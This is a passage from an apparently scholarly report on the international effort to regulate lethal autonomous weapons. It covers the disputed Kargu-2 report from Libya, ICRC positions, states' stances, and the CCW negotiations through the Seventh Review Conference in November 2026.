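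The sensor's advantage depends on two further assumptions. One is that the crew checks as many vehicles as the sensor. If the crew has time to check only 100, it makes 2 mistakes, while the sensor makes 10 among 1,000. The other is that the sensor's error rate stays the same everywhere. If it rises to 5% in a town with unfamiliar vehicles, the sensor wrongly flags 50 out of 1,000 and does worse than the crew.

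The US would not dispute the arithmetic, since it already tells commanders to consider how many civilians are likely to be in the area. But the example shows why a lower error rate alone does not make a weapon safe to use.

### What the UN panel reported from Libya

The best-known battlefield report comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated violations of the arms embargo on the country. In 2020, forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

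That describes what the weapons could do. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in this fighting or that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, and its use of the word "or" leaves open whether ordinary drones carried out the attacks. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces. The journalist James Vincent took it to refer to the forces in general, in a Verge article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

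Readers of the panel's report drew different conclusions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, wrote in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the panel had revealed the use of autonomous weapons. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, calls it only "a possible use". The drone's manufacturer had advertised machine learning that could respond to targets including people, but it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

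It would be hard to find out who was right. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst Vincent interviewed, pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is in control. Theatrum Belli, a French military blog, adds that the panel worked mostly at a distance and would have needed to intercept the drones' radio signals to know which was in control. The panel's account of the attacks also gives no figures for civilian harm, so it could not settle whether autonomy reduces it, even if the drones did act alone.

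### Weapons in use up to 2026

A 2017 SIPRI survey found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. According to the ICRC, 49 of them met its definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 helped people recognise targets but left the decision to a person. In August 2021, five months after the Libya report, the ICRC still described autonomous weapons as "highly constrained in their use". Hinds told Swissinfo in 2024 that armies were still remotely piloting or overseeing even drones that manufacturers advertised as autonomous.

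The ICRC is more worried in its later accounts. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the ICRC (2025) wrote of the "increasing use" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Its position paper of March 2026 says that people still supervise almost all of them in real time and that many are fixed in place. But the ICRC also sees armies moving towards more types of target, swarms and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. It argues that autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, because the enemy can hack them, feed them false signals or use decoys.

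In August 2026, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters that armies were already using autonomous weapons in "broader environments" and that this raised the risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), from the same week, states that the UN and Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use. The reporters may have been using a narrower definition than the ICRC's. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* counts missile defences on warships as fully autonomous weapons in use, but says that no such weapon is known to have attacked people. In a working paper that month, the ICRC (2026) likewise discussed the dangers that autonomous weapons used against people would pose "if developed".

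The ICRC may know more than it publishes, because its delegates work in war zones and, according to Hinds, it generally raises particular uses of weapons in confidence with the armies involved. Its public statements are therefore better evidence of where and how armies use autonomous weapons in general than of how many civilians the weapons have harmed.

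## Where states stood at the end of 2021, and what followed

In 2018 the states that wanted new law already outnumbered its open opponents, but in December 2021 they still could not start negotiations. The outcome depended on how many states wanted a treaty and whether the CCW would let them negotiate one; neither the legal arguments nor the evidence about harm settled the dispute.

### What states asked for

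In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) sorted governments for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots after the April 2018 expert meeting, which 84 countries attended.

| Position in spring 2018 | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ban fully autonomous weapons | Pakistan (the first, in 2013), Chile (2016), Brazil (2017), Austria and China (April 2018), and 21 others | 26 |
| Negotiate new law, without calling for a ban | Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Zambia | 6 |
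| Do not support negotiating new law | Australia, Belgium, Germany, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey | 7 |
| Explicitly reject negotiations | France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States | 5 |

The lists probably undercount both camps. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had asked in March 2018 for a binding instrument with "prohibitions and regulations", and a group of African states wanted one "at the earliest". The Campaign seems to have counted a bloc's members only if they also spoke individually. On the other side, about two dozen states, mostly European, told the April meeting that they saw no need for new law at that time.

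The Campaign kept no separate list of states that preferred a non-binding agreement to a treaty, and some of these states opposed a treaty. France and Germany had proposed a political declaration in 2017. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct in December 2021. In 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in submitting a paper of "principles and good practices", which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists.

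China is hard to place in the table because its delegation told the Campaign that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Under such a ban, an army could legally design, test and stockpile the weapons. A ban on use alone suits the CCW, whose full title refers to restrictions on the "use" of certain weapons. But a state that owned the weapons could start using them at short notice, so its rivals would have good reason to build their own. Violations would also be hard to prove, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows. Excluding China, the Campaign had 25 states supporting a ban.

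### The Campaign's ban and the ICRC's proposal

The Campaign used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The ICRC used a broader definition that also covers weapons under such control, so in May 2021 it proposed banning only two kinds and regulating the rest.

The Campaign's and the ICRC's demands are more similar than they seem. A warship's missile defence with an alert crew might fall outside the Campaign's ban because people still control it. Under the ICRC's rules, it would be an autonomous weapon that stays within the limits. In both cases, somebody has to decide how much control is enough. The demands differ more clearly over weapons that target people. The ICRC would ban all of these, even if the user tightly restricted the time and place of the attack, whereas the Campaign's 2018 wording would ban only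 those that lacked meaningful human control.

The ICRC's combination of bans and regulations was also close to what the Non-Aligned Movement had requested three years earlier. Campaigners, including Article 36, one of the Campaign's founders, welcomed it. They saw the ICRC as a valuable ally because it had expressly declined to ask for a ban in 2015.

The opponents did not change their position. Russia's September 2021 paper rejected a treaty but accepted many of the same limits as good practice. The American code of conduct would likewise have addressed armies' use of the weapons without binding them by treaty. The ICRC's proposal may have narrowed the disagreement over what the limits should be, but states still disagreed over whether to make them legally binding.

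### From the guiding principles to the Sixth Review Conference

The CCW parties had already failed to open negotiations in November 2018. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018), they agreed at five minutes to midnight on the last day of their annual meeting to keep talking in 2019, with less time and no clear objective. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that Russia had blocked the consensus needed for negotiations, apparently at the same meeting.

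In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Besides confirming that humanitarian law applies, the principles state that:

- people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine;
- interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use is lawful;
- states should ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command;
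- states must review the legality of new weapons;
- they should consider physical security, hacking and the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons;
- they should assess and reduce risks when designing and testing them;
- they should consider how the technology might help armies comply with the law;
- they should not describe the technology as if it were human;
- they should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology;
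- the CCW is an appropriate forum for the issue.

Each side could find something it wanted in this list. The ICRC had insisted on human responsibility, the United States had argued that autonomy could help armies obey the law, and Russia had worried about civilian technology. But the principles do not ban anything or specify what a commander must do before activating a weapon.

They also refer to "human-machine interaction" where the ICRC would have said "human control", probably deliberately. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that belongs to the Campaign, describes an expert meeting, apparently the one in August 2019, at which both countries objected to naming human control as a critical issue. Russia also objected to the idea of the experts developing aspects of a "normative and operational framework". The phrase still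 went into the group's next mandate, perhaps because it could mean either a treaty or a handbook.

Under that mandate, the experts were supposed to give the Sixth Review Conference a report in December 2021, but they could not agree on one. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the 2021 meetings ended with a summary by the chair, Marc Pecsteen of Belgium, which listed possible elements for recommendations. The conference therefore started without an agreed proposal from the experts.

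The CCW's review conferences take place about every five years and are its main occasion for large decisions. This one ran from 13 to 17 December. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for an "ambitious plan" on new rules. *Killer Robots Aren't Science Fiction* (2021) quotes Maurer telling the delegates that autonomous weapons raised ethical concerns about "substituting human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes". Thirteen states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, spoke as a group throughout the week. Most of them soon co-sponsored papers calling for a treaty.

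The conference told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UNODA, 2022), but did not open negotiations. The group was to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention" and "other options related ...". It had ten days of meetings in 2022 to do so.

Supporters of a treaty could cite the mandate's reference to the existing protocols, which are binding, and opponents could cite its reference to "other options". Under the mandate, "relevant ethical perspectives" should also guide the work, which was a small gain for the ICRC because Russia had opposed its ethical argument.

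### How a few states decided the result

The CCW had 125 parties in December 2021. According to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), people following the talks named Russia, India and the United States among the states with doubts about a new treaty. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* attributed the talks' failure mainly to Russian and American opposition. Amnesty is a member of the Campaign, but its account fits what both governments had written in their papers.

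Under the consensus rule, opponents only had to withhold agreement to block new law. If the talks produced nothing, existing law would continue to apply, which was what they wanted. Supporters had the same veto, but it was much less useful to them, because if they had rejected the weak mandate, they might have lost the expert group and would still have had no treaty.

The consensus rule also hides changes in states' views. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists a joint closing statement by 16 states, including Austria, Brazil and Chile. Belgium, Germany and Sweden joined them, although in 2018 the Campaign had counted all three as opponents of new law. Such a shift could decide a majority vote, but it made no difference in the CCW while Russia or the United States still objected.

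Switzerland delivered that joint statement. Its disarmament ambassador, Felix Baumann, warned that "the pace of technological development risks overtaking our deliberations". Neil Davison, from Durham's department, called the outcome "a real missed opportunity". Isabelle Jones of the Campaign said in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the outcome fell "drastically short" of what most states wanted.

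By the end of 2021, the ICRC had asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons and many governments supported one, but the CCW's states parties had promised only to consider measures.

### From 2022 to November 2026

In 2022, twelve states submitted a commentary calling for a binding instrument, ten submitted a roadmap to a new protocol, and eight submitted a paper titled "Protocol VI", for what would be the CCW's sixth protocol. All of these states belonged to the group of thirteen. The experts met on 7–11 March and 25–29 July that year. An ICRC statement headed "7–11 March 2021" is almost certainly from the March 2022 session.

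In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, who had succeeded Maurer as ICRC president, jointly called on states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. The ICRC does not usually set governments a deadline alongside the head of the UN.

The CCW moved more slowly. At its annual meeting that November, Russia rejected every procedural proposal the chair made during a full day of debate, and the parties had to meet informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. They then agreed on a new mandate in private. The experts were to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025), which left the legal form undecided for another three years.

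Supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for the resolution, which mainly requested a report on states' views. Another resolution followed in November 2024. Later that month the CCW's annual meeting ended "without notable progress", according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

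The expert group finished its elements in September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on UN documents, reports that under these elements states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration, area and scale, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. Much of this resembles the ICRC's third recommendation. But the ICRC pointed out that the group had agreed on no prohibitions, not even the ban on unpredictable weapons, which had wide support.

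Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that 76 states wanted negotiations by then. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a little over half of the 128. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW parties to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States now voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, which in 2018 had wanted a ban on use, abstained. The American change is less abrupt than it looks, because this text called for much more than the 2023 one.

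The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with rival plans on the table:

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
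| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument, legal status open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document more easily than a treaty and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied that they could deal with the remaining disagreements during negotiations. Midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the highest count so far. The 98 may not be comparable with the 76 in September, since a state can support a treaty in principle without asking for talks to start at once.

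*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wants a treaty. On Friday afternoon the draft still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Supporters gave up one element after another, and by about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

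This happened behind closed doors, so some of the account is hearsay. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States but gives specific last-night objections only for Russia. The evidence against the United States is that it had asked for a non-binding text in a working paper more than two weeks earlier. With Russia holding out, American diplomats may not have needed to object at the end. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that campaigners blamed mainly Russia for the obstruction.

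The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now write the instrument itself and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it in 2028.

A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so either power could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. The two powers probably resisted in part because a treaty could still create the stigma that Durham had described and that the United States had wanted to avoid in 2018.

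Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it less favourably. The ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity, as Davison had in 2021, and repeated its call for a treaty. Løvold argued that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The CCW experts next meet on 1 March 2027.
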